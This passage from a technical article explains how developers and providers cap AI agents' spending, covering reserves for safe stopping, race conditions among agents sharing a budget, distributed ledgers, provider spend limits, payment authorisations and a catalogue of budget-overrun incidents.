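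A pause can also last until a person decides what to do. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar limit that pauses an agent's session while keeping its history and working environment. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) shows how a developer's program can detect the pause and raise, lower or remove the limit. A new limit must be higher than the amount the session has already used.

Anthropic calls the budget hard, but the request that crosses the limit still finishes, so a session with a 50-cent limit may pause at 53 cents. The limit is therefore soft, and each thread of work can overshoot it by at most one request. During the pause, the session accepts the results of actions already under way but makes no new model requests, so the agent can't write a final report or finish a partial change until somebody changes the limit.

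### Killing a late job or letting it finish

Control programs repeatedly read a sensor, calculate a command and send it to a machine. If a calculation runs late, the program can kill it and keep using the previous command, or let it finish and delay the next calculation. Killing it wastes little if the next calculation starts from a fresh measurement. If the late calculation is nearly done, letting it finish may be better. Killing every late calculation is dangerous when overruns are frequent, because the machine may go a long time without a new command.

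Burns and colleagues note that many control tasks can drop a job without much effect on safety or function. If an important job overruns, their scheme lets it continue up to its cautious time estimate, then recovers time by skipping a job that has not started, so no work stops halfway. A task may skip only one job in any extended interval.

An agent's next call usually builds on the previous one, so a stop can waste the whole run. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to process millions of records within a budget of 5 million weighted tokens. The agents could check their balance at any time and knew that the program would stop them at the limit. The program stopped 21 of 60 runs for reaching the token budget, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that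 labelled thousands of samples and soon used up the remaining tokens.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the stop. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the overall number of runs that fell short of the same model's performance on individual records dropped only from 48 to 47. More budget helped some agents, but most of the weak results had other causes. The repeats were new runs, so chance may explain some of the changes.

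Signs of progress can help a program decide whether to kill a run or let it continue. In a study by Twist and colleagues, 94% of the responses that used all 32,000 tokens without answering contained a repetitive loop, while 99% of those that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered contained none. A loop is therefore a much better reason to stop at once than length alone. However, the researchers looked for loops in finished responses, so a detector that works during generation would need its own test.

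The agent's own forecast is less useful. Lin and colleagues asked agents partway through a task to estimate how many more tokens they needed or to answer "impossible". The agents tended to be too optimistic, so a forecast of failure deserves more trust than a forecast of success.

### Keeping enough back to stop safely

To stop at a safe point, the program has to keep back enough money to reach it. If *F* is the most that a final answer and clean-up can cost, the program admits an ordinary action only if

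*S* + *R* + *r* + *F* ≤ *B*.

Suppose the example agent needs up to two calls to finish, so *F* is $0.48. At typical costs, the program admits 66 ordinary calls instead of 69 and can still pay for both final calls. A fixed *F* becomes too small if the history grows. In the earlier ten-step task, the prompt could reach 140,000 tokens, and a single final call could cost $0.54. Clean-up that ordinary code can do, such as closing files, needs no model call.

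The same kind of reserve works within a single response. Twist and colleagues ended the reasoning after a set number of tokens by inserting the marker that closes it, which left the remaining tokens for an answer. With the best setting, the share of problems that CodeReason-7B solved rose by almost 20 percentage points. Llama-R1-8B used about 61,000 tokens per correct answer instead of 300,000. They chose the best settings after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance should expect smaller gains. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a hosted model often lack.

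An agent may fail to deliver a final answer even when it has the budget for one. Agents in *R³-Bench* could still submit answers after using up their actions, but under a tight budget, incomplete or badly formatted submissions caused 27% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's classified failures on problems that the hindsight division had selected.

An agent is safer if it has a usable result before its budget runs low. *BOSS* (2026) describes a method for answering questions under a hard token budget. At each step, the program returns its current answer, generates another candidate, or compares the candidates it has. Once it has one answer, it can stop between any two calls and still return an answer.

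Saving checkpoints, or states from which the agent can resume, has a similar effect for longer work. If the program saves one after every ten calls, stopping the example agent wastes at most $2.40 of its work. The eight agents that delivered no file could have saved a rough version first and improved it later.

Stopping between two actions can do harm even if each action is safe to complete. Suppose an agent renames a column in a database and then updates the software that reads it. If the budget runs out after the first action, the software stops working. The program can prevent this by treating the two actions as one and reserving $0.48 for both. With only $0.30 left, it would start neither action, even though that would cover the first.

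Changing the order of the work can also make a stop harmless. For example, the agent could add a new column with a copy of the data, switch the software to it, and delete the old column last. If nothing else changes the data in the meantime, the software works after each step. Undoing a half-finished change is less reliable, because some external effects are permanent. But if the agent is deleting the wrong files, the program should stop it immediately, because each further step does more damage.

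## Dividing one budget among several agents

When several agents check a shared balance at the same moment, as two did in an earlier example, the possible overshoot grows with the number of agents. Suppose eight agents share the $10.00 cap and have spent $9.70 between them when they all check the balance at once. Each finds $0.30 left, enough for a call that costs at most $0.24, and starts one. The eight calls could cost $1.92 together, bringing the total to $11.62. Even at the typical cost, they would add $1.14, for a total of $10.84.

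Programmers call this a race condition, since the outcome depends on the order in which operations finish. Agents trigger it easily because a model call takes seconds, and if the program records the cost only afterwards, every other agent reads an outdated balance in the meantime.

### Three ways to prevent the race

The simplest remedy is one ledger with a lock, so that only one agent at a time can check the balance and reserve from it. The first agent reserves $0.24, and the program refuses the other seven because only $0.06 is left. The lock only has to cover the check and the reservation. If the program held the lock for the whole call, eight calls of ten seconds each would take 80 seconds instead of about ten.

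A developer can also split the budget in advance, giving each of the eight agents $1.25. No agent then has to consult a central ledger, but if only two agents have work, $7.50 goes unused. Even if all eight are busy, each has to stop after eight typical calls with $0.11 left, so the group makes 64 calls instead of the 69 that a shared ledger would eventually allow.

Leases are a compromise in which a central ledger gives each agent a small amount at a time, perhaps $0.50, for its exclusive use until the lease expires. Prepaid telephone accounts use small grants in a similar way.

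| Remedy | Delay | Idle budget | If the central ledger is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One locked ledger | One request to the ledger per call | Only the reservations of calls in flight | No agent can start a call |
| Allowances split in advance | None | Whatever each agent doesn't need | Agents carry on |
| Short leases | One request per lease | Up to one lease per agent, here $4.00 in all | Agents carry on until their leases run out |

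Showing every agent the current balance is not a substitute for enforcing the limit. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. Showing the agents a live count lowered the median from 70 commands to 29, but four of five runs still exceeded the limit. When the program refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also kept all five runs within the limit.

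Each version was run only five times, but the limit itself doesn't need statistical support because a program enforces it by refusing the 21st command. The limits' effect on the work is uncertain. Teams with quotas fully passed the task in four of five runs, compared with two of five under the shared ledger. However, the ledger runs also had to meet a separate sign-off requirement, so the difference may have nothing to do with how the budget was divided.

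A shared ledger can be unfair to slower agents. When Khan ran four agents at once on a shared budget of $0.05 in the Rig framework, they spent $0.0400 in total, but one made 11 calls and another only two. A developer can guarantee each agent some work by giving each one its own allowance and leaving the rest of the budget in a shared pool. For example, a $10.00 budget could give eight agents $0.75 each and leave $4.00 in the pool.

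### Allowances that add up to the cap

Ye and Tan formulate a conservation rule for an agent that delegates work. If the parent has a budget *B* and gives its children allowances *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *B*.

They suggest first keeping back 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected costs. The parent can divide the rest in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each job, or equally if it has no estimate. It can also let the children request amounts, with a maximum so that none claims too much. When a child finishes after spending *c*<sub>*j*</sub>, the difference goes back to a shared pool:

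available = reserve + the sum of (*b*<sub>*j*</sub> − *c*<sub>*j*</sub>) over the finished children.

Suppose a parent agent with $10.00 keeps $1.00 in reserve and gives a researcher $4.50, an analyst $3.00 and a writer $1.50. If the researcher spends $3.20, the remaining $1.30 raises the reserve to $2.30, which the parent can use to help the other two. If the researcher spends $5.20, the $0.70 overrun reduces the reserve to $0.30. The reserve can absorb overruns of up to $1.00. Beyond that, total spending exceeds the $10.00 cap if the other agents spend their full allowances.

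Ye and Tan tested the rule on a pipeline of this kind, in which a researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked through 50 topics. The agents' allowances could total at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher was limited to six web searches. The allocation rule held in all 50 trials, even the one mentioned earlier in which an agent with a 40,000-token allowance used 56,000.

Both results are true because the rule governs what the parent allocates, and the agent exceeded what it could consume. The program checks the sum of the allowances before the children start, using numbers it already has. Fifty trials without a violation show that this check works, but they say little about spending. A limit on total consumption needs two inequalities:

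*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *B*.

The conservation rule ensures only that the agents' allowances add up to no more than the shared budget. Their total consumption is certain to stay within that budget only if every agent stays within its own allowance, and the monitor couldn't ensure this because it read an agent's usage only after each call. Ye and Tan state their law in terms of consumption but tested it in terms of allocation.

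The overrun of 16,000 tokens exceeded the recommended reserve, which would be 10,000 to 15,000 tokens here. The pipeline may still have stayed under 100,000 tokens if the other agents used less than their allowances. Reserving each call's maximum token use from the agent's own allowance would guarantee that the pipeline stays under that limit.

### Making a copied budget a compile error

A lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan uses the ownership rules of the programming language Rust to catch some of these mistakes before the program runs. Every value in Rust has one owner. Passing most kinds of value to another function or task transfers ownership, and the compiler rejects code that later uses the value through its first owner.

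Khan's budget is a value of this kind, with no operation for copying it. Splitting a budget uses up the original and returns two smaller ones with the same total. Spending from a budget also uses it up, and returns the remainder and a receipt for claiming a refund later. A program therefore won't compile if it gives one budget to two agents, spends the same budget twice, or keeps using a budget after splitting it. Computer scientists call such a type affine, meaning a program can use each value at most once. The program may also discard a budget unused, which wastes money but can't cause spending to exceed the cap.

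To test what this adds, Khan had a parent delegate to three agents that ran at the same time. The program estimated each agent's call at 31 units (thousandths of a cent), but each call actually cost 23. Khan ran each version 30 times.

| Version | Cap | Runs over the cap | Agents admitted | Average spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter, no lock | 60 | 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Python, shared counter, locked | 60 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
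| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Rust, shared counter, locked | 60 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) |

Without a lock, each agent compared its own 31 units with the full budget of 60, so all three went ahead. The three alternatives never exceeded the budget: a locked counter in Python, a locked counter in Rust, and a split budget, which Khan tried with two caps. With the cap of 60, the split budget gave each agent 20 units, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so the program refused all three calls even though the full budget could have covered one.

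The correctly locked Python counter kept to the cap just as well as the ownership types, but the types also prevent the faulty version from compiling. Khan translated the unlocked pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all of them. This check is useful because testing can easily miss the fault. The three calls cost 69 units in total, so the same unlocked code would have stayed within any cap of 69 or more. Khan found this kind of race in 11 of the 110 cases in the full catalogue, which includes missing features and requests as well as the 63 confirmed incidents.

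As in the retry-loop test, Khan's 30 repeats were almost identical, so each row is closer to one observation than to 30. The types can't correct an estimate that is too low, and they protect a budget only within a single running program, so two copies of the program on different machines could each create a $10.00 budget.

### Mistakes in the code that divides a budget

*Concordat*, the Python library described earlier, splits budgets while the program runs. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's budget. If the parent has a limit on tokens, tool calls or dollars, the library also prevents it from creating a child with no limit on that resource.

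Version 0.0.3 had two defects that the developer fixed in the next version. The first was that it accepted negative amounts. If a parent with $10.00 gave a child −$5.00, the subtraction raised the parent's own budget to $15.00. The conservation rule doesn't catch this error, because $15.00 and −$5.00 still add up to $10.00. The rule is safe only if no allowance is negative. *Concordat* now also requires amounts to be finite, which excludes infinity and the special value "not a number". In Python, any greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" is false, so a check that refuses an allowance larger than the balance would let it through.

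The second defect was that the library's agent runners did not stop a child agent that had used up its dollar budget, so even a correct split could have no effect. A developer who tests only whether the allowances add up would miss both defects.

A program can also enforce the wrong count. In Heng's first TeamBench runs, a guard on the budget made no difference. It limited an internal count that the task already kept within bounds, while the teams issued 22 to 67 shell commands against a limit of 20. The guard worked in later runs only after Heng changed it to count the same commands as the test.

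### Agents that start further agents

The conservation rule works across any number of levels if every agent that delegates has to follow it. Suppose an agent with $10.00 gives a child $4.00, and the child gives $1.50 to each of two helpers and keeps $1.00. The helpers can divide their shares further, but they can't increase the total. Suppose instead that each new agent received its own $10.00 cap. If one agent started three others, and each of those started three more, the 13 agents would have a combined limit of $130.00.

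Repeated splitting can also leave each agent with too little money to use. If $10.00 is split among 50 agents, each gets $0.20, and none of them can reserve a $0.24 call. The parent should therefore refuse to create an allowance smaller than the cost of the most expensive single action the child needs.

Zhang's *Agent libOS* avoids some of this waste by counting each charge against the agent that acts and all its ancestors. A parent with $10.00 could give two children limits of $6.00 each. If one spent its full $6.00, the other could spend only the $4.00 left in the parent's account. The limits can add up to more than the budget because the parent doesn't transfer any money when it sets them. But every reservation has to check all the accounts up to the topmost ancestor in one indivisible step, so the agents still depend on a shared ledger.

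Delegation can also duplicate a budget by accident. If a parent agent gets no reply to its request for a new agent and sends the request again, it may create two agents, each with its own budget. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a ledger that returns the existing record when a request is repeated, even from a different session or machine. Only a new confirmation from the user can authorise another budget.

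A similar problem occurs when branches rejoin. Suppose two agents each refer a reviewer to the same $1.00 allowance. If the reviewer's program adds the two references, it records $2.00. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) prevents this by tracking which units of the original budget each allowance contains. A program can merge allowances only if they have no units in common, and it must use up the old ones in the same step.

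### Budgets spread over several machines

Agents can overspend a shared budget if each machine keeps its own copy of the balance and synchronises it later. Suppose two machines lose contact with each other while both copies show $0.24. Each pays for a $0.24 call and records a balance of zero. When the connection returns, the copies match, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the agents have spent $0.48.

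Zhu and Wang show that better synchronisation can't solve this. A machine that is cut off can't check whether another machine has already spent the last $0.24. If the rules let each of them spend it when cut off, both may do so. To keep a hard limit, a machine that is cut off must therefore either refuse the call or spend from a share that the system reserved for it before the connection failed. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes the same conflict between availability and consistency in services that count requests across many servers.

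Large online services use local shares to limit traffic. DynamoDB's request routers keep local allowances and occasionally top them up from a central service, according to *Notes on Amazon's DynamoDB USENIX ATC'22 Paper*, a blog post about *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022). Airbnb gives each dispatcher in its key-value store a fixed quota at the start of every period, and the dispatcher rejects requests once the quota is gone. Both systems limit a rate. A lifetime cap never refills, so the central ledger has to keep an exact record of every lease, including those held by machines that have crashed.

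Khan sketches such a lease service for agents, in which ownership types would protect each lease on the machine that holds it, but leaves its full implementation and evaluation to future work. The hard part is deciding when the ledger can take back a lease from a machine that has stopped responding. Zhu and Wang illustrate this with a coordinator that may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B:

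1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator stops waiting, takes back A's allowance and gives it to B.
4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers had permission for two payments but made three, even though the allowances added up correctly at every step. Waiting longer in step 3 could not rule this out, because a timeout is not evidence that the payment failed.

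Zhu and Wang give each allowance a generation number and send every payment through a gateway that checks the number. To take back A's allowance, the coordinator first tells the gateway to reject new requests with the old number. This doesn't cancel a payment the gateway has already accepted, so the coordinator also needs proof that the gateway never accepted A's request. Without that proof, the money stays reserved or the coordinator writes it off for good.

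Their ledger accounts for the whole budget at all times:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

Money moving between machines is in transit, and neither machine can spend it until the transfer settles. An amount becomes uncertain once the request may have reached the gateway. If $10.00 has been issued, the entries might be $6.00, $1.00, $0.48, $0.24, $2.04 and $0.24. The last $0.24 may never have paid for anything, but recording it separately lets the developer see how much of the budget the failures have cost.

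Zhu and Wang prove that total charges stay within the issued budget if the gateway sees every paid action and enforces a maximum charge for each. They checked the protocol by exhaustively exploring small cases and by deliberately crashing two processes that shared a database. The limit held in every case they ran, but they did not test the protocol in a production system. A developer who calls a model provider directly would first have to add such a gateway.

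## Capping money when charges are reported late

A ledger can enforce a limit only if it includes what each action cost. A program can calculate that cost from the usage record within seconds of the response. Many spending limits instead rely on the provider's billing system, which can take minutes or hours to register a charge, and the agent keeps spending in the meantime.

### How far spending can run ahead

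Suppose agents spend money at a rate *v* and the spending control reacts to each charge after a delay *D*. By the time it stops them, they can have exceeded the cap by

*v* × *D* + *F*,

where *F* is the cost of the calls still in flight. The delay includes the time needed to record a charge, the wait for the next comparison with the cap, and the time before every server starts refusing requests.

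A group of agents that makes 20 calls a minute at the typical cost of $0.1425 each spends $2.85 a minute. If charges are reported ten minutes late, the group spends $28.50 beyond the cap before the cap can be enforced, so a $10.00 cap leads to a bill of at least $38.50. Four calls still in progress at that point could add another $0.96.

The $28.50 is a forecast based on the typical cost. If every response used all 8,000 output tokens, the agents would spend $48.00 in the same ten minutes. A hard limit must be based on the highest rate at which the agents can spend.

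A late meter can still support a hard limit if something else restricts that rate. The developer then stops the agent when its reported spending reaches

*B* − (*v*<sub>max</sub> × *D* + *F*).

Suppose a program allows one call at a time and at most 20 calls in any ten minutes. Those 20 calls can cost up to $4.80, and a call already running when the ten minutes began can add up to $0.24. If the control stops the agent once reported spending reaches $4.96, the total can't pass $10.00. No threshold works for the group making 20 calls a minute, because that group can spend more than the cap before the first charge appears.

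Providers can enforce a rate limit faster than a spending limit. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, output tokens count against a per-minute limit as the model generates them, and developers can set lower limits for a workspace, a subdivision of their account. A workspace that uses its full limit of 80,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens a minute spends about $0.48 a minute at the example's prices. The threshold needs some allowance because tokens read from the cache cost money but don't count toward the input limit, and because an agent that has been idle can briefly exceed the average rate.

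### What the providers' own controls do

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let requests continue, from hard limits, which block requests until the next month. Customers can set a hard limit for an organisation or a project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a hard limit for a single API key, which suits an agent that has its own key. OpenAI says spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because the block takes time to reach all its servers.

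Anthropic caps most customers' monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on their usage tier, and lets them set a lower cap. It refuses requests once spending reaches either cap. A limit on a customer's default workspace may not count some spending, including sessions of Anthropic-hosted agents, but the organisation-wide limit counts those sessions.

Google has two overlapping systems for capping spending. Google's *Billing* describes monthly caps for projects that use its Gemini models, based on figures that can be up to about ten minutes late. Batch jobs and agent sessions can overrun these caps. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a broader system covering Gemini and three other services, although each cap applies to one service in one project. Willison's *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) says Google launched this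 system in July 2026, and InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports its general release in November.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, updates the figures in its Budgets service at most three times a day, and can then send an alert or apply a policy that the customer chose in advance. In August 2026, AWS extended a separate service, which only sends alerts about unusual spending, to other companies' models on its Bedrock platform (AWS, 2026). AWS has begun to offer some customers a monthly limit that pauses a whole project.

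Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes budgets for agents on the company's data platform. The customer writes small programs and chooses the percentage of the budget at which each one runs. For example, one might send a warning at 80% and another might revoke access at 100%. Forecast spending can also trigger a program.

The table applies the documented delays to agents that spend $2.85 a minute.

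| Control | Effect at the limit | Documented delay | Spending during the delay | Who pays for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses requests | No figure | Unknown | Not specified |
| Anthropic spend limit | Refuses requests | No figure | Unknown | Not specified |
| Google cap on a Gemini project | Blocks the project's Gemini use | About 10 minutes | $28.50 | Customer |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses one service | No figure | Unknown | Customer |
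| Snowflake, low-latency budget | Runs the customer's action | Up to 2 hours | $342 | Not specified |
| Snowflake, standard budget | Runs the customer's action | Up to 8 hours | $1,368 | Not specified |
| AWS Budgets | Sends an alert or applies a policy | 8–12 hours between updates | $1,368–$2,052, plus any billing delay | Customer |
| AWS project limit | Pauses the project | No figure | Unknown | Apparently AWS |

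Snowflake recommends an alert at 80% of the budget so that somebody has time to respond. With a budget of $1,000, these agents would spend the remaining $200 in 70 minutes, possibly hours before the alert arrived. Google Cloud likewise suggests a cap slightly below the amount the customer can afford. The margin needed depends on the spending rate, and a slight margin is too small for fast agents.

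Khan recommends budget actions on AWS Bedrock for limiting a session, and rates them above any check in the customer's own software. If these are the actions in AWS Budgets, they are much too slow, because an hour-long session can end before the cost figures change.

Customers can also weaken a limit by accident. If somebody lifts a Google Cloud cap to let one job finish, the cap doesn't trigger again that month unless they also raise its amount. Snowflake's revocation has no effect on a user who can still reach the agent through another role. If a request starts in Snowflake's assistant, CoWork, the cost counts towards CoWork's budget even when an agent does the work.

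Enforcement can do permanent damage too. About four days before a project is forecast to reach its limit, an optional AWS control pauses whatever costs most. For a customised model running on reserved capacity, pausing means deleting the capacity and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so the customer has to train the model again. A runaway agent may also reach the limit too quickly for the forecast to provide four days' notice. At $2.85 a minute, the example group would reach $20, the smallest limit AWS allows, in about seven minutes.

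Willison argues that providers should make hard caps the default and let customers remove them by ticking a box. The main objection is that a business may prefer a large bill to an application that stops working. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic. Willison expects most customers to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000. The case for default caps is particularly strong with agents, which can run up charges overnight when nobody is reading email.

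### Checking before the request

A provider can avoid the reporting delay by checking the budget before it accepts the work. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes how a service for renting quantum computers rejects any task that would cost more than the remaining budget. The check is relatively easy because the price depends on how many times the customer asks the machine to run the task, which is known in advance.

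AWS announced a similar control for language models at the start of December 2026. Its Chinese-language press release, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能，让企业更有信心在生产环境中规模化部署AI*, describes dollar budgets for users and groups that the new Bedrock Gateway enforces before a request reaches the model. 何 (2026) reports in *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能 智慧模型路由助企業大砍半數成本* that the gateway blocks further calls once spending reaches the set amount. This limit is soft unless the gateway also reserves each call's maximum cost.

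Anthropic documents a gateway that companies can run themselves to limit each developer's spending on Claude. The gateway checks the developer's recorded spending before every request and adds the new cost after the response, so spending can exceed the limit. If its database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default. A company that wants no unmetered spending has to change that setting. A cap set for the organisation applies to each developer separately, so a $500 cap allows 20 developers to spend $10,000 in total.

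### Models without a known price

A dollar limit also fails if the program doesn't know a model's price. Docker's *Budget* says that such models don't count towards its cost limit. The software displays a warning that some spending has no price, but the agent can keep calling the model without reaching the limit. Developers can enter a price themselves or limit total tokens, which doesn't depend on prices.

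Anthropic's gateway charges a model it can't identify at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The typical call would then count as $0.2375 instead of $0.1425, so the agent would stop too early if the model's prices were the same as Sonnet 4.6's. If the model's prices were higher than the default rates, the gateway would record less than the agent spent. To keep a hard limit, the program has to refuse models without a price or charge them at the highest price the agent could be charged.

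The gateway also estimates the cost of responses that the client cancels before the usage record arrives. It counts one output token for about every four characters already sent. Anthropic calls this a floor. It prevents a cancelled response from counting as free, but it isn't a sound estimate.

### Who pays for the excess

Google holds users responsible for any overspending during the ten-minute delay, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, and Google Cloud applies the same rule to its caps. OpenAI once had this rule too. In the forum thread *Monthly set payment limit being exceeded*, elektra complained that requests still succeeded after spending had passed the monthly limit. A reply quoted OpenAI's settings page at the time: "you are still responsible for any overage incurred".

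AWS describes its project limit as "the most you'll pay per month", and its explanation of how to restart a paused project mentions "usage that was not charged". These phrases suggest that AWS absorbs any cost above the limit, although it doesn't promise this outright.

A provider can enforce a hard cap on the customer's bill, even if it stops the agent late, by forgiving any charges above the cap. The agent can still consume more than its limit.

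### Payments with a maximum fixed in advance

Some payment systems set a maximum charge before the seller delivers anything, much as a program does with a reservation. These systems matter for agents that buy goods or services from sellers other than the model provider.

A card payment often has two steps. The seller first asks the bank that issued the card to authorise an amount, and the bank holds that much of the customer's money or credit. The seller then "captures" the payment, sometimes days later, by collecting the actual amount, and the bank releases the rest. In some trades the capture can exceed the authorisation. For example, a restaurant can add a tip, and a fuel pump may authorise only a small amount before the driver fills the tank.

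A hold can also expire before the seller collects. The customer's balance then looks larger than it is, as it would if a program released a reservation after a timeout. The agent's program should therefore keep the payment amount set aside in its own records until the final charge arrives, plus a margin if the seller can increase the charge. For a $6.00 meal with a possible 20% tip, it would set aside $7.20.

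A prepaid balance limits spending, but a customer can still overspend it because Google may cut off usage late. Google then deducts the negative balance from the customer's next purchase. OpenAI likewise lets requests in progress settle after a ChatGPT workspace has used up its shared credits. Automatic top-ups weaken the limit much more. Google recommends them to prevent interruptions, and a customer who turns them on also needs to set a monthly maximum for them. Even without top-ups, one agent can use up the balance shared by every project on a Google billing account, which stops them all.

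Payment protocols for agents build a maximum amount into each payment. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent give a seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount, until an expiry date. The x402 protocol, introduced by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has an "upto" scheme in which the buyer signs a maximum amount and the seller charges according to use. This suits model calls, because neither side knows their cost in advance.

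A maximum on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent that signs ten authorisations of $1.50 has committed $15.00, even if every seller stays within the maximum. The budget program therefore has to reserve the full amount of each authorisation until the seller charges or the authorisation expires. It must also allow for any cost outside the authorised amount, such as a currency conversion fee. Since the seller usually measures the use, the agent should be prepared to pay the maximum.

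Khan describes another arrangement, a payment service called ATXP that rejects requests once an agent's wallet is empty. The rejection comes after the agent has sent the request, which Khan considers a drawback. This doesn't weaken the spending limit as long as ATXP rejects the request before the seller starts any paid work.

### Credit limits in automated trading

Stockbrokers face the same problem at much higher speed. A faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads a report. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. Their systems must reject any order that would push a customer's total, or the broker's own, past a credit or capital limit set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their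 price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders.

The SEC expects brokers to count orders toward a limit when they enter them, before the trades go through. This is the admission rule *S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B* with open orders as reservations. An order to buy 100 shares at no more than $50 each reserves $5,000, even if the final price is lower. An order to buy at the market price has no maximum, so the broker has to estimate one, as a developer would for a model call without an output cap.

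The rule also requires brokers to keep direct control of these checks, with narrow exceptions, so a customer's trading program generally can't change its own limit. Denying an agent access to its budget ledger serves the same purpose. The comparison holds only up to the purchase, because shares can lose value afterwards and a limit on orders doesn't determine the eventual loss. The legal standard is only that controls be "reasonably designed", which doesn't guarantee that they will work.

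In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lacked such a check, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. At that rate, even a one-minute delay would have meant losing roughly $10 million. The SEC found that Knight had capital limits but had not connected them to anything that could block an order. Knight's main monitoring tool tracked positions only after the trades.

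### What the catalogue of incidents shows

The losses in Khan's catalogue are much smaller. Khan searched the reports filed on 21 GitHub projects for building agents, looking for words like "budget" and "infinite loop". Each project had at least 1,000 stars from users and either offered a budget setting or had a report about runaway costs. Khan kept 110 of 167 candidate reports: 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for missing budget features, and five borderline cases.

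Khan sorted all 110 cases, including those without a confirmed incident, by their main cause.

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the user could not see | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget control | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The order of the causes is uncertain because a second person who sorted the cases independently agreed only moderately with Khan about the causes (kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). They agreed much more on whether a case was a fault, an acknowledged gap or a request (kappa of 0.84).

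The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently written software. It can't show how often they occur, because Khan chose projects partly for having such failures and didn't count the runs that stayed within budget. Khan found no case where a budget stopped an overrun before anyone had paid, but users rarely file a report when a limit works.

Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found possible cases in 12 of them. One person classified these cases, often from only a report's title and first comment. Even if every classification is right, 12 out of 20 is the share of projects with at least one such report, and a project with many users is likely to get one eventually.

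In two of the cases in the catalogue, the limit was apparently missing, since Khan reports no cap that failed. In one, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the agent kept repeating the step that shortens its history. This was about $59 a day, so even a control that reacted a day late would have stopped the agent roughly $59 past its cap. The other case was the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 for one user of the search tool Danswer.

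The agent framework Mastra had a token limiter, but it failed because the software did not apply it on every pass through the agent's loop. In another Mastra case, a model that kept track of the agent's work used up to two million tokens in a single call. At $3 per million input tokens, a two-million-token call would use $6.00 of the example's $10.00 cap, and a budget that counted only the agent's own calls would not include it.

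A Gemini customer's prepaid balance also failed to limit spending. In *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a respondent explained that a batch job had finished before the meter registered its tokens. The respondent recommended a hard spending cap, but Google warns that batch jobs can exceed its project caps. The respondent's other suggestions, counting the input tokens first and capping the output, are more useful because together they set a maximum cost before the job starts. At ordinary prices, a batch of 1,000 typical calls could cost up to $240, so a developer with $10.00 left would know not to submit it.

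## Limiting side effects

A spending cap limits how many model calls an agent can make, but not what it does with them. At the example's prices, 100 output tokens that delete a customer record cost $0.0015, while 50,000 tokens of reasoning that change nothing outside the model cost $0.75. The tianpan.co blog post *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* points out that a gateway usually checks the budget between model calls. If one response requests three tool calls, all three run before the next check. If one of them books a flight, cutting off the agent's budget afterwards doesn't cancel the booking.

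### Why side effects are the hardest case

Side effects can't be summed the way dollars or tokens can, because they have no common unit. For example, there is no agreed rate for converting a leaked password into hours of lost service or misdirected emails. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) therefore lets a budget track money, data loss, availability and legal exposure separately.

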